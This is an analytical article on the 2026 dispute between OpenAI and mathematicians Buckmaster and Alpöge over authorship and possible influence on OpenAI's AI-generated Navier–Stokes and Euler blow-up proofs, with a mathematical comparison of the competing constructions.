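| Proposals | Either the pair post Euler and OpenAI posts Navier–Stokes a day later, or Buckmaster alone writes the Navier–Stokes paper | The two sides brainstormed options, one of them a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author | OpenAI's post: a concurrent release and a joint announcement, planned before the calls |
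| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | He never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work | The first text promises the credit to both men |
| Going public | He would do so if OpenAI released its result in the way proposed | Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press if OpenAI announced its result | None |
| The career remark | "Why would you ruin your career?" | He asked why anyone would risk a career over such accusations, and retracted the remark on the spot | Bubeck's public apology |
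| The reply about being nice | It followed when Buckmaster asked what the career remark meant | No response in TNW's report | None |
| The later text | It questioned whether Buckmaster was being rational | No response in TNW's report | Buckmaster's quotation of one sentence |

### "Very little human input"

Bubeck used this phrase in his text to Alpöge, before he spoke to Buckmaster. On the call, OpenAI's side showed Buckmaster a prompt and told him that the model had simply received the problem statement. Corrections then began to arrive over the internal chat. Buckmaster says he learned that an entire team had worked on the problem, that this was one of several things they had tried, and that they had used "an insane amount of compute". The prompt he had been shown also turned out to have been written by Codex, at the request of someone at OpenAI.

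OpenAI confirmed most of Buckmaster's list two days later in its own post. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, an OpenAI employee from outside the team wrote that all of Buckmaster's statements on this point "sound true". The employee thought Bubeck's phrase was ambiguous, because reasonable people could describe a few days of prompting towards a 100-page proof as either very little human input or a fair amount.

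The accounts differ slightly on how the work began. Buckmaster understood that it had started on the unforced problem, while OpenAI says it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups of agents. The order matters to whether rumours led OpenAI to work on the forced problem. Buckmaster also did not get an immediate answer when he asked when the first prompt was sent. Eventually, he says, they agreed that OpenAI had sent it in the past few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company. The September 1 start date that OpenAI later published is consistent with this.

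The corrections can be read in Bubeck's favour, since someone trying to hide the team's role is unlikely to have passed them on during the call. But he must have known about the team he was working with, so the most likely explanation is that he meant mathematical ideas and Buckmaster took him literally. Even so, Buckmaster had heard the story change several times in one conversation and had received no answer to his question about training, so he had reason to be wary of whatever OpenAI proposed next.

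### The two proposals

OpenAI says it had planned to offer the pair a concurrent release and to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The plan assumed that they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and it no longer made sense once Bubeck learned during the call, to his surprise, that they had solved Euler instead.

Buckmaster describes two proposals, both of which he declined. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. OpenAI would then say that the pair deserved the Clay Prize and were the "closest humans to the problem". Under the second, the Euler result would again come first. Buckmaster alone would then write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that an internal OpenAI model had resolved it.

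Only the second proposal excluded Alpöge, and only from a Navier–Stokes paper that nobody had yet written. The first involved no new joint paper, and Buckmaster describes the Euler result in it as "our" result. Several summaries do not clearly separate the two proposals. Willison writes that OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish or to let him write a paper about its result, but that Alpöge "would not be invited as a co-author", which a reader could easily apply to both options. eChai Ventures says in its introduction that OpenAI twice asked Buckmaster to drop his co-author, without saying from what. Scientific American describes the second proposal correctly, reporting Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI offered him sole authorship for Navier–Stokes.

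Bubeck describes that offer a little differently. He and Altman both say "lead author", which normally implies other authors, presumably from OpenAI, whereas Buckmaster says he would have written the paper alone. The two sides may have left this vague, particularly if they were brainstorming, as Bubeck says. Buckmaster, however, describes the same ideas as firm offers that he turned down.

Bubeck also says he wanted to give the pair access to OpenAI's internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves. This could have given them a proof of their own to publish, although they would have known from the start that one existed. Bubeck says he did not know how to handle giving the company's internal technology to an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster doesn't mention the idea in his statement, and TNW's report doesn't make clear whether Bubeck ever proposed it to him.

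### Which paper Alpöge was to be left off

Buckmaster writes that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". He also writes that Bubeck said it was "so annoying" that Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and that everything would be simple if he didn't. Bubeck remembers saying "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He says he said this while they were discussing the rewrite of OpenAI's proof, because he felt an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work.

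Buckmaster doesn't say which paper he meant, and the denial contradicts him only if he meant the Euler paper. He more likely meant the Navier–Stokes paper, because his sentence comes straight after the second proposal, in which that is the paper at issue, and both proposals assume that the pair will post the Euler paper together. However, the word "removed" fits the Euler paper better, since it already had authors.

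Bubeck's first text also supports this. When he thought the pair had their own Navier–Stokes proof, he promised both of them the academic credit, even though he believed the project was at least partly Anthropic's. Alpöge's employer became a problem once they began discussing authorship of OpenAI's proof. That promise would be hard to explain if Bubeck had set out to deny a rival's employee credit for the pair's own work.

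In a post that commenters on Hacker News reproduced, Altman conceded that OpenAI had offered authorship to Buckmaster but not to Alpöge. He wrote, "We felt it was challenging to offer the same to Levent". The post confirms that Alpöge's employer was the reason for the different treatment. Altman added that Alpöge had been unwilling to talk or coordinate anyway, and that OpenAI was open to other solutions. He didn't concede a threat or any use of the pair's data, so one commenter went too far in calling the post an admission of everything Buckmaster had alleged.

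A company might reasonably hesitate to put a competitor's employee on a paper about its unreleased model, and rewriting a 100-page proof would also mean working closely with the people who had run that model. But Bubeck had already offered, in his first text, to share everything with Alpöge, including the human prompts, and a commenter pointed out that papers with authors from competing companies are common. Buckmaster had also contributed no more to OpenAI's proof than Alpöge had. If their year of joint work entitled Buckmaster to write it up, it entitled Alpöge too. It was a lot to ask Buckmaster, in an afternoon, to accept sole or leading credit for the next step in a project he had shared.

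### The internal Anthropic models

According to TNW, Bubeck cited the pair's admission that they had used internal Anthropic models as another reason for not treating Alpöge as an independent academic.

Buckmaster's and Alpöge's public remarks on the collaboration that week don't settle whether they had used internal Anthropic models. Buckmaster gives the versions of the OpenAI models he used, but for Anthropic he writes only "Claude", which could mean a version on public sale or one that only employees can use. Alpöge's remark that the work was nothing institutional doesn't identify the version either. The pair's November acknowledgment of help from Anthropic makes Bubeck's claim more plausible, but they didn't say that the models were internal, and the unforced proof they credited to those models came after the forced proof under discussion in September.

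If Bubeck is right, Buckmaster's description of the collaboration as "purely" personal is hard to defend, because no outside mathematician could have bought the same help. The use of models that outsiders could not buy would also have given Bubeck a fair reason to wonder whether he was dealing with Anthropic.

TNW doesn't give the timing of Buckmaster's admission. If he volunteered it before they discussed the rewrite, it could have shaped Bubeck's view of who should be an author, but if it came up afterwards, it is a justification Bubeck found later. Anthropic could settle the underlying question by saying which models Alpöge used and on what terms.

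### The offer of a Millennium Prize

On September 8 Alpöge added an allegation that is not in Buckmaster's statement. He wrote that he had overheard a loud conversation in the hallway in which somebody offered a Millennium Prize if he would "just be removed from the paper". eChai Ventures notes that nobody else has confirmed this. Alpöge may have been close enough to overhear Buckmaster's call, but he doesn't say whether he could hear OpenAI's side or only Buckmaster's, and he doesn't identify the paper.

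In his statement, Buckmaster instead connects the prize with the first proposal, which left Alpöge's authorship alone, and says that OpenAI was to say "we" deserved it. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had offered to suggest that "they" should get the prize. Since the two sides agree on this detail, it is probably right. Alpöge may have merged two things he overheard, the praise for both men and the offer of a paper to one of them. Or somebody may have mentioned the prize again while discussing the second proposal, and Buckmaster may have left that out.

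The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize, so the most OpenAI could do was recommend the pair and not compete with them for it. OpenAI said on September 8 that it didn't intend to claim the prize.

### "Why would you ruin your career?"

Live Science used this line as the headline of its article *Why would you ruin your career?*, which describes it as a "stark warning" in Buckmaster's telling. According to both men, it came after Buckmaster said he might go public.

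Buckmaster says he had declined both offers and told OpenAI that if it released its result in the way proposed, he would make public what had happened. In reply, he was asked the question about ruining his career. He answered that he was an academic and asked why going public would ruin his career. He was then told that if he didn't want the speaker to be nice, "then I don't have to be nice." Buckmaster doesn't name who said either line, but Bubeck has since acknowledged making the career remark.

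Bubeck says the call had turned hostile before that. He describes "a litany of slander", including a threat to go to the press with unfounded accusations if OpenAI announced its result, and says he then asked why anyone would risk their career over such accusations. He has apologised for what he calls an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he retracted the remark on the spot. A Hacker News reader quoted more of the apology, where Bubeck says the remark was "the opposite of what I was trying to convey". The reader complained that OpenAI's side had quoted a mathematician, evidently Buckmaster, as saying "there is nothing you can do, I simply do not trust you", but had not quoted the career remark.

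Buckmaster and Bubeck describe Buckmaster's threat differently. In Buckmaster's version, OpenAI could have avoided a public fight by releasing the proof another way. In Bubeck's, as TNW paraphrases it, any announcement would have started the fight, which is closer to a demand that OpenAI keep its result to itself. Buckmaster says he threatened to publish an account of what had happened, while Bubeck says he threatened to publish accusations. Bubeck may be describing things Buckmaster said on the call but left out of his later statement, which accuses nobody.

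Taken alone, the career question could be a warning that Buckmaster would hurt his own career if he publicly accused a company of theft and turned out to be wrong. That seems to be what Bubeck says he meant. It could also be a threat that OpenAI would damage Buckmaster's career. The line about being nice makes the second reading more likely, because there the speaker is talking about what he himself might do. But that line still isn't a clear threat to anyone's career. OpenAI had just offered to let the pair publish first and to praise them for it, and "not nice" might have meant withdrawing those offers and publishing at once.

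By Buckmaster's account, he asked what the career remark meant, and Bubeck answered with the line about being nice. The question was an obvious moment to take the remark back, so if Buckmaster has the order right, his account is hard to reconcile with an immediate retraction. Bubeck may have retracted the remark a few minutes later and now remember doing so immediately. Buckmaster mentions no retraction, though he might have left one out if he didn't believe it. In TNW's report, Bubeck responds to the career remark at length but doesn't address the line about being nice, which is the more damaging of the two.

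### After the calls

Alpöge later received a text proposing that he and Bubeck speak one on one. It included the sentence "I don't know if Tristan is being fully rational right now." Buckmaster quotes it but doesn't say whether Bubeck or someone else at OpenAI sent it. Alpöge declined and said that OpenAI should talk to Buckmaster. Bubeck emailed Buckmaster that night to ask for another conversation on Monday, and Buckmaster didn't reply.

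Bubeck complains that Alpöge refused repeated requests to attend any of the meetings, which made Bubeck feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Buckmaster's account confirms that Alpöge stayed away and turned down at least one invitation. His absence was awkward because his authorship was in question and he wasn't there to object or to explain Anthropic's part. But an invitation to talk without Buckmaster, which included a remark about Buckmaster's state of mind, was a poor way to fix the problem. Buckmaster could only see it as an attempt to divide the two of them, regardless of who wrote it or how sincere it was.

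TNW points out that no independent process has tested either account. Some of the evidence should still exist. The complete text thread would show who doubted Buckmaster's rationality and what else the message said. OpenAI's internal chat from that afternoon would show what Bubeck's colleagues corrected and when, and perhaps what they understood him to be offering. Bubeck's email from Sunday night could contain an apology or a revised proposal, either of which would support his version. Unless somebody recorded the calls, the second OpenAI employee on them is the only witness besides the two men to what was said, especially the line about being nice and the retraction.

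## Whether word of the unpublished work steered OpenAI

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI to start on the Millennium problems. They disagree about whether word of the pair's project also led OpenAI to the forced version of Navier–Stokes. Hearing that a rival has solved a famous problem gives a company a reason to try it without revealing how to solve it.

OpenAI says it heard that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium problems and only later realised whom the rumour concerned. Some reports overstate even the part both sides agree on. Quanta Magazine, for example, writes that OpenAI admits its work was inspired by rumours about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI also says it started partly because its new model had suddenly improved, so it might have tried the problems soon anyway, though perhaps not that week.

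### The trail of the rumour

The most widely read version of the rumour came from Andrew Curran, who writes about AI on X. In a post that had 3.4 million views and that eChai Ventures reproduces, he predicted that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes, that experts were reviewing the proof, and that Anthropic would announce it before its stock market listing. Elliot Glazer, who leads mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and posted what he had heard, in order. He wrote that Curran had no independent information.

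| Date (2026) | Who heard or posted it | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before September 2 | Glazer, thirdhand from an OpenAI employee | Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem |
| September 1 | OpenAI | Somebody had resolved two Millennium problems |
| September 2 | Glazer, from a friend at OpenAI | It was two problems; the friend's source then said they had garbled it |
| September 2 | Buckmaster, from a colleague at NYU | Anthropic had resolved a major open problem |
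| By September 3 | Alpöge, from people he hasn't named | Somebody had passed information about the pair's progress to OpenAI |
| Probably September 3 or 4 | Curran, in public | Claude had solved Navier–Stokes |
| Around September 5 and 6 | Glazer, from people he doesn't name | Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture "true" |

The date of Curran's post is uncertain. eChai Ventures puts it about two days before Buckmaster's email, which would make it September 1, but also says that the rumour had been circulating since Friday and that the post spread over a weekend. Glazer lists the post after an essay that Tao published on September 3, which fits a later date better.

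If the later date is right, Curran's prediction can't have started an effort that began on September 1. OpenAI would have acted on something earlier and probably less public, although Altman attributed the effort to "rumors on the internet" and Bubeck called them viral, according to TNW. This matters because outsiders can read Curran's post, which mentions neither blow-up nor a force, but don't know what people said in private.

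Glazer's list gives some independent support to OpenAI's account. The two-problem version he heard from his friend on September 2 matches what OpenAI says it had heard the day before. He also found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside the company. eChai Ventures concludes that every version came back to an OpenAI employee. That conclusion is too strong, because Glazer also mentions a mathematics professor who had heard from a "credible source" that the problem was Hodge, without saying where the source worked, and Buckmaster's colleague had heard the story from an analyst in the UK.

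Glazer's search also does not show that the rumour began inside OpenAI. Alpöge and Buckmaster did have a major unpublished result, so somebody who knew of it may have told others about it, and the people repeating the story may not have known where it came from.

A coincidence helped strengthen the rumour. Tao's essay used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could damage a field, and included details of an imaginary proof and its Lean file. Some people took this as a hint that a real proof existed, and Tao had to explain that he knew of no significant developments and that the discussion was hypothetical.

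### What word of mouth could have conveyed

Glazer later heard that the original rumour said Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and Hodge true. Hodge is a Millennium problem in geometry. For Navier–Stokes, "true" would most naturally mean statement A or B, that unforced solutions stay smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster were working towards the opposite answer, so anyone who followed this version would have started in the wrong direction. "True" might only have been a careless way of saying "solved", but Glazer stressed the word and treated it as a reason to dismiss the whole rumour.

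The tips Alpöge received are harder to assess. They suggest somebody had given OpenAI information about this particular project, but neither man has said who sent them, exactly when they arrived or what OpenAI was supposed to have learned. Buckmaster's phrase "information about our progress" might mean only that the pair had solved something, or it might mean that they had used a smooth force.

OpenAI's public denials don't clearly rule out that an employee heard somebody describe Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not "see" any of the pair's work, and Bubeck told Scientific American and other outlets that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

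Bubeck and his colleagues probably did not have a detailed description of the argument, though. When they contacted the pair on September 6, they still believed, based on the rumour, that the two had solved Navier–Stokes. Anyone who knew the argument well would have known that it was for the Euler equations. But someone who had heard only that the pair were using a force could still have been wrong about which equations they had solved.

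OpenAI also heard directly from both men that week. Bubeck says Alpöge contacted an employee on Wednesday, apparently September 2, and Buckmaster sent his email the next day. Buckmaster didn't name an equation, but he is known for his work on singularities in fluids, so a mathematician who read the email could have guessed that the problem was Navier–Stokes and that the answer was probably that solutions can break down.

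Both messages came after OpenAI's run began but possibly before its most important decision, which was to move its agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. By OpenAI's figures, the agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so the run began on September 1 or early on September 2. OpenAI moved the agents after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours. Even if the group that produced that result was among the first to start, it can't have finished before September 3, the day of Buckmaster's email.

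OpenAI says it moved the agents because of the Euler result, which would have been reason enough without any rumour. But by then at least one person at the company probably knew that one of the two people on the rumoured team was a specialist in fluids. OpenAI hasn't said whether the people who moved the agents knew this. If they did, the email may have made them more confident about the choice of problem, though they couldn't have learned from it to use a force.

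### The forced route

Buckmaster argues that a model doesn't arrive at the forced problem in a few days from the problem statement alone. The official text weakens this argument, because C and D explicitly allow a smooth force. As Popular AI points out, the forced version was not "a workaround invented after the system found an easier neighboring problem". Mathematicians habitually leave the force out, but C permits one, so a model given that text could choose to include it.

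OpenAI says it assigned separate groups to C and D. If those groups were there from the start, nobody needed a tip to put the forced problem on the list. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many agents worked on each version or whether the balance changed, so a hint could have influenced how many it gave to the forced version, even if that version had been on the list since September 1. OpenAI also published this description after Buckmaster had called the word "forced" a red flag, so it may have written it partly to answer him.

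The method and its remaining gap were also public. Quanta Magazine describes a smooth force as the remaining hurdle for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to the one Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested in papers OpenAI cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the web, and an agent looking for earlier work on forced blow-up should have found those papers quickly.

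Buckmaster's argument still has some force. Quanta Magazine says that computer-assisted proofs had become the dominant approach to these problems, so an agent that followed most of the literature would have taken that approach. If OpenAI had given one model only the problem statement, as Buckmaster says he first heard on the call, it would be surprising for the model to reach the forced route within days. It is much less surprising for thousands of agents to reach it when some were assigned C and D and all were encouraged to try different approaches.

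The order in which OpenAI tried the problems could still change this assessment. Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that work had started on the unforced problem, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI starting equally on all four statements. That order would fit the rumour that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", since a team that had heard this might well begin with A and B, and something would then have led it to the forced version later.

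The Euler result gave OpenAI a reason to look for a breakdown in Navier–Stokes, but it didn't involve a force, so it explains only part of such a change. The agents or the team might have added a force for mathematical reasons. Viscosity adds a term that an Euler solution doesn't balance, and C allows what is left over to go into the force, provided that it stays smooth. Or somebody might have heard that the pair were using a force.

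But Buckmaster may have misunderstood what he heard. He was reporting corrections that Bubeck received by internal chat during a tense call, and he mentions the Euler problem in the same sentence. OpenAI's Euler problem was unforced, so "started on the unforced problem" might have referred to Euler.

Scientific American's first report attributed to Buckmaster the claim that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to forcing after learning of the pair's work, but his statement doesn't describe such a switch. He wrote that information about the work had reached OpenAI before it sent even its first prompt. He clearly suspected that the information had affected the route OpenAI took, but he did not say that anyone had told him so.

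### Kevin Bryan's intermediate view

The Toronto economist Kevin Bryan wrote in a September 8 post, which eChai Ventures reproduces, that OpenAI had chosen its AI's path partly because of "rumors of a strategy that might work". But he also wrote that OpenAI had not trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's input and that the insinuation was unfair.

OpenAI says rumours led it to try the problems. Bryan's first claim goes well beyond that, saying the rumours included a strategy and that OpenAI used it. If somebody at the company told him this, it would be the best available evidence that word of mouth influenced OpenAI's approach. But he names no source in the post, and he may have been summarising Buckmaster's statement, which had been public for hours.

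The same uncertainty applies to his denial about training. He made it without qualification before OpenAI had published its account. Later that day, the company said only that the pair's data was unlikely to have contributed. His position is at least coherent, since OpenAI could have received a tip about a promising direction without any of the drafts reaching the model.

### The records that would settle it

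The most useful record would be the first prompt to each group of agents, with the time OpenAI sent it. If the C and D prompts date from September 1, OpenAI's account of the start is correct. If they date from after the messages of September 2 and 3, Buckmaster's suspicion is much better supported. Codex wrote the prompt he saw on the call, so the instructions people gave Codex matter too.

An hourly count of the agents on each version of the problem would show whether and when OpenAI moved effort towards the forced one. TNW lists the release of the agents' logs among the things that would settle the dispute. The logs should show when an agent first opened the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa papers, and whether it found them on its own or after a follow-up prompt from a person.

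OpenAI offered to show the pair all of its prompts, which would help establish the dates but not why the team chose those prompts. To find that out, somebody would have to read the team's internal messages from the last days of August to September 5 and look for any mention of Alpöge, Buckmaster or a force before the agents had proposed one.

Alpöge holds some of the evidence. He could publish the tips with the senders' names removed, along with whatever he wrote to the OpenAI employee that Wednesday. If the senders said only that OpenAI had heard about a breakthrough, the tips add little to the public rumour. If they said that OpenAI had heard about the smooth force, OpenAI would need to explain who heard it and whether that person had any part in directing the agents.

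## How similar the two groups' proofs are

If the pair's drafts had shaped OpenAI's model, its proofs might contain ideas found only in those drafts. Mathematicians can partly check this because both groups have published proofs. OpenAI's Euler proof uses a mechanism closer to the pair's than its Navier–Stokes proof does, although OpenAI has stressed how different the Euler proof is from their work. The Navier–Stokes proof, which caused the dispute, follows a different plan.

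### The terms that have to cancel

Solving the first Navier–Stokes equation for the force gives

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

The hard part is to find a flow that blows up while the right-hand side stays smooth.

A much simpler equation, dx/dt = x² + f, shows how a blow-up can need either no force or an infinite one. Here x is a single number that changes over time, and f is the force. The function x = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Its derivative is 1/(1 − t)², which equals x², so f is zero. The function x = 2/(1 − t) also becomes infinite at t = 1, but its derivative is 2/(1 − t)² while its square is 4/(1 − t)². It therefore needs f = −2/(1 − t)², which is also infinite at t = 1.

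In a fluid, the terms have to balance like this at every point in space. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, at time τ before the singularity, the top speed is roughly τ^(−1/2) and the radius of the fast core is roughly τ^(1/2). The rate of change ∂u/∂t is about the speed divided by the remaining time, or τ^(−3/2). Friction is about the speed divided by the square of the radius, which is also τ^(−3/2). With a millionth of a time unit left, each of these terms is around a billion, yet the sum of all the terms and every derivative of that sum have to stay finite. Each derivative in space makes the individual terms about a thousand times larger.

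### The layered construction

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtain the cancellation by assembling a flow from infinitely many layers, each far smaller than the one before. Laín-Sanclemente, who has written papers with both of them, divides the method into nine steps. In outline, they are:

1. Find an instability through which an existing flow can amplify a small disturbance.
2. Write the solution as a sum of layers, and require the first n layers together to solve the equation for every n. Subtracting the equation for the first n − 1 layers leaves an equation for layer n, with the older layers as its background.
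3. Choose the shape of each layer so that its effect on itself almost cancels. The equation for layer n then becomes linear. For the Boussinesq equations, sine waves that fade out at a distance have this property.
4. Make layer n so small that the older flow is almost exactly linear across it. A few ordinary differential equations then describe how the layer moves, stretches and grows.
5. Introduce layer n through the force, let layer n − 1 amplify it, and then let layer n amplify layer n + 1. Each stage is much shorter than the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.
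6. Put everything neglected along the way into the force.

A slow layer can still amplify the next one, because the amplification depends on the slow layer's velocity gradient. The gradient is roughly the layer's speed multiplied by its frequency, the number of oscillations per unit of length. For example, a wave with a speed of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000,000 has a gradient of about 1,000. The speeds of successive layers can therefore shrink to zero while their gradients grow without limit.

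The last step made the force rough. Suppose layer n has speed Aₙ and frequency qₙ. In Laín-Sanclemente's estimates, the neglected terms in the vorticity equation have size about Aₙ · Aₙ₋₁ · qₙ₋₁², which tends to zero because the speeds fall extremely fast. But taking one more derivative multiplies an error by qₙ, and the result contains Aₙqₙ, the layer's vorticity, which can't tend to zero if the layers are to produce a blow-up. So the derivatives of the errors may be infinite at the singular time, even though the errors are small.

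In published work using the method, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2023) reached a force with just under one and a half derivatives for the Euler equations (*Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations*). For the Boussinesq equations, Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa (2025) reached just under 1.155 derivatives. For the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker friction, Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng (2024) reached barely more than one derivative (*Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations*).

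The porous medium equation was an exception. In 2024 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa found a blow-up for it with a force that was smooth in space, though not yet in time. They corrected each new layer to a higher order of accuracy than the last, so that the errors shrank faster than taking derivatives enlarged them. According to *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, they expected that further analysis would make the force smooth in time. The main method for getting a smooth force was in print about a year before Buckmaster and Alpöge began their project, though nobody had yet made it work for the Euler equations.

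### What the pair added

Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu supplied the missing smoothness in time for the porous medium equation. They worked with periodic flow, whereas the earlier result was for flow on an infinite plane.

Their Boussinesq proof needed a new way to make the layers grow. It starts with cold fluid above warm fluid. A parcel that moves upward enters colder, heavier surroundings, so buoyancy pushes it further up. Suppose the background temperature falls with height at the rate A, and add a wave with frequency k whose direction makes an angle φ with the vertical. If Θ is the strength of the wave's temperature variation and Ω is the strength of its vorticity, then

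dΘ/dt = (A sin φ / k) Ω

dΩ/dt = (k sin φ) Θ

Each quantity amplifies the other, and both can grow like e^(√A · sin φ · t). The wave's own temperature gradient becomes very steep and serves as the background for the next, smaller wave.

The growing vorticity comes with a shear that would spoil the growth of the next wave. Alpöge and Buckmaster prevent this by using the external force to briefly rotate the temperature gradient and the wave together, which reverses the production of vorticity. They choose the rotation so that the vorticity returns to zero just as the wave's direction becomes vertical. At that angle sin φ is zero, so the wave stops changing and keeps its steep temperature gradient while the next one grows.

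This differs from the earlier Boussinesq construction by Córdoba and his co-authors, in which the layers follow a version of the pendulum equation. Alpöge and Buckmaster also replaced the sine wave with one that is exactly linear near its centre, and placed every later layer inside that linear region. They still credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the underlying strategy and the idea of raising the order of correction as the layers get smaller.

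The pair's published Euler proof uses the same mechanism in three dimensions. Alpöge and colleagues explain that the flow is symmetric about an axis and rotates around it. Circulation, a measure of that rotation, replaces temperature, and the force again steers each layer until the unwanted vorticity disappears. The calculation is harder because the coupling's strength varies with distance from the axis.

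### OpenAI's Euler proof

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* also adds ever smaller waves, each of which amplifies the next. But it uses a different type of wave, and it has no force to introduce the waves, steer them or account for the errors.

Let M be the velocity gradient of the flow already in place. A new wave has a vector m, which gives the direction in which it oscillates, and a vector v, which gives the direction and strength of its velocity. They change according to

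dm/dt = −Mᵀm

dv/dt = −Mv + 2m (m · Mv) / |m|²

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. In the first equation, the existing flow turns and squeezes the wave. In the second, the flow amplifies or weakens the wave's velocity, and the last term keeps v at right angles to m, as incompressibility requires. These are the equations of Craik–Criminale waves, the type that gave the pair's unreleased "smooth criminale" proof its nickname.

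When such a wave has grown, it leaves a strong shear at the centre of the flow. That shear amplifies the next wave while the older flow slowly turns it. OpenAI's paper shows that the new wave ends up strong enough, and at a suitable angle, to amplify the one after it in the same way.

The paper cites Fabijonas and Holm, who proposed stacking Craik–Criminale waves on one another, and Le Dizès and Leblanc, who showed that such a stack generally satisfies the equations along only one particle's path. OpenAI therefore corrects each wave until the whole flow is an exact Euler solution before adding the next.

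Without a force, every wave also has to be present from the start. OpenAI therefore prescribes how each wave displaces the fluid when its strong growth should begin, and then finds an initial disturbance that leads there. These disturbances are so small that even infinitely many add up to a smooth starting velocity. If the resulting flow stayed smooth for too long, it would have to stay close to the flows built at each stage. The gradients of those flows grow without limit, so the resulting flow must break down.

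Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, rewrote the argument as an exposition of more than 100 pages. He is well placed to compare the methods because he works at Córdoba's institute in Madrid and has written papers with both Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. He describes OpenAI's construction as successively adding oscillatory layers, and he lists the 2024 porous medium cascade among related work. He also notes that the proof gives a latest possible time for the breakdown but not the exact time or place.

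OpenAI's paper also acknowledges the connection, noting that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used one layer of vorticity to amplify a smaller one. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof and OpenAI's are therefore versions of the same general construction, but only one uses a force, which steers the layers.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Viscosity makes a cascade of small layers harder to sustain. It damps a wave at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency, which weakens the smallest layers fastest. A Navier–Stokes blow-up also requires the speed itself to become infinite, so growing gradients alone are not enough.

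OpenAI's 166-page proof gets the growth from a single vortex. Fluid spirals towards a vertical axis and leaves along it, upward on one side of a dividing layer and downward on the other. Moving inward makes the fluid rotate faster, and the outflow makes room for more fluid to follow. Friction carries some of the rotation outward, but not enough to stop the speed from growing.

The core shrinks while keeping nearly the same shape. Its radius is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its height to τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The height shrinks slightly more slowly than the radius, which is why OpenAI compares the core to spaghetti. This stretching is extremely gradual, since the remaining time τ must shrink by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for the ratio of radius to height to halve. Even so, the stretching lets the rotation outpace friction more and more as the singularity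 approaches.

To leading order, neither the core nor the fluid circling far from the axis needs an external force. But the two flows don't match in the ring-shaped region between them, and an external force that made up the difference would become infinite.

OpenAI fills the gap with small oscillating pulses, each forming a complete ring around the vortex. Their velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum they carry does not. For example, some fluid moves outward while rotating slightly faster than average, and some moves inward while rotating slightly slower than average. Both movements carry rotation outward. One family of pulses could not supply the right mixture of rotation and vertical momentum, so OpenAI combines two.

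An extremely small external force starts each pulse. The shear around the core amplifies the pulse but also shortens its wavelength until friction damps it out. OpenAI adds pulses on finer and finer scales as the singularity approaches, then corrects the remaining errors order by order until the remainder is smooth. That remainder is the main part of the external force.

Like the pair's proofs, this proof uses a smooth force, small waves that an existing flow amplifies, and corrections of increasing order. But in a layered construction each wave makes the next one grow, whereas here the growth comes from the vortex, and the pulses repair a mismatch around it. Laín-Sanclemente lists both OpenAI papers under layer cascades. His other category, solutions that keep their shape as they shrink, seems to fit the vortex in the Navier–Stokes paper at least as well.

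The pulses resemble convex integration, in which oscillations supply a missing transport of momentum. OpenAI's paper cites Daneri and Székelyhidi for this use of oscillations, and it also cites Buckmaster's work with Vicol. All of the cited work was public. The paper's account of earlier work does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, and its alphabetical reference list has no entry between Caffarelli and Daneri, where Córdoba would appear. The European Mathematical Society wrote that OpenAI cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, presumably referring to the Euler paper.

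| Proof | Force | Mechanism | Acknowledged debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with Coiculescu, porous medium | Smooth in space and time | Layers, each amplified by the one before | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof for the same equation |
| Pair, Boussinesq | Smooth, and steers each layer | Buoyancy amplifies layers of warm and cold fluid | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and their Boussinesq paper with Laín-Sanclemente |
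| Pair, published Euler proof | Smooth, and steers each layer | As for Boussinesq, with circulation in place of temperature | The Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa programme |
| Pair, unreleased Euler proof | Smooth | Craik–Criminale waves, by the pair's account | Not public |
| OpenAI, Euler | None | Craik–Criminale waves, each amplified by the shear of the one before | Craik and Criminale for the waves; cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa on layers |
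| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Smooth, and starts each pulse | One shrinking vortex, with pulses that cancel the mismatch around it | Studies of waves in shear flows, and Daneri and Székelyhidi |
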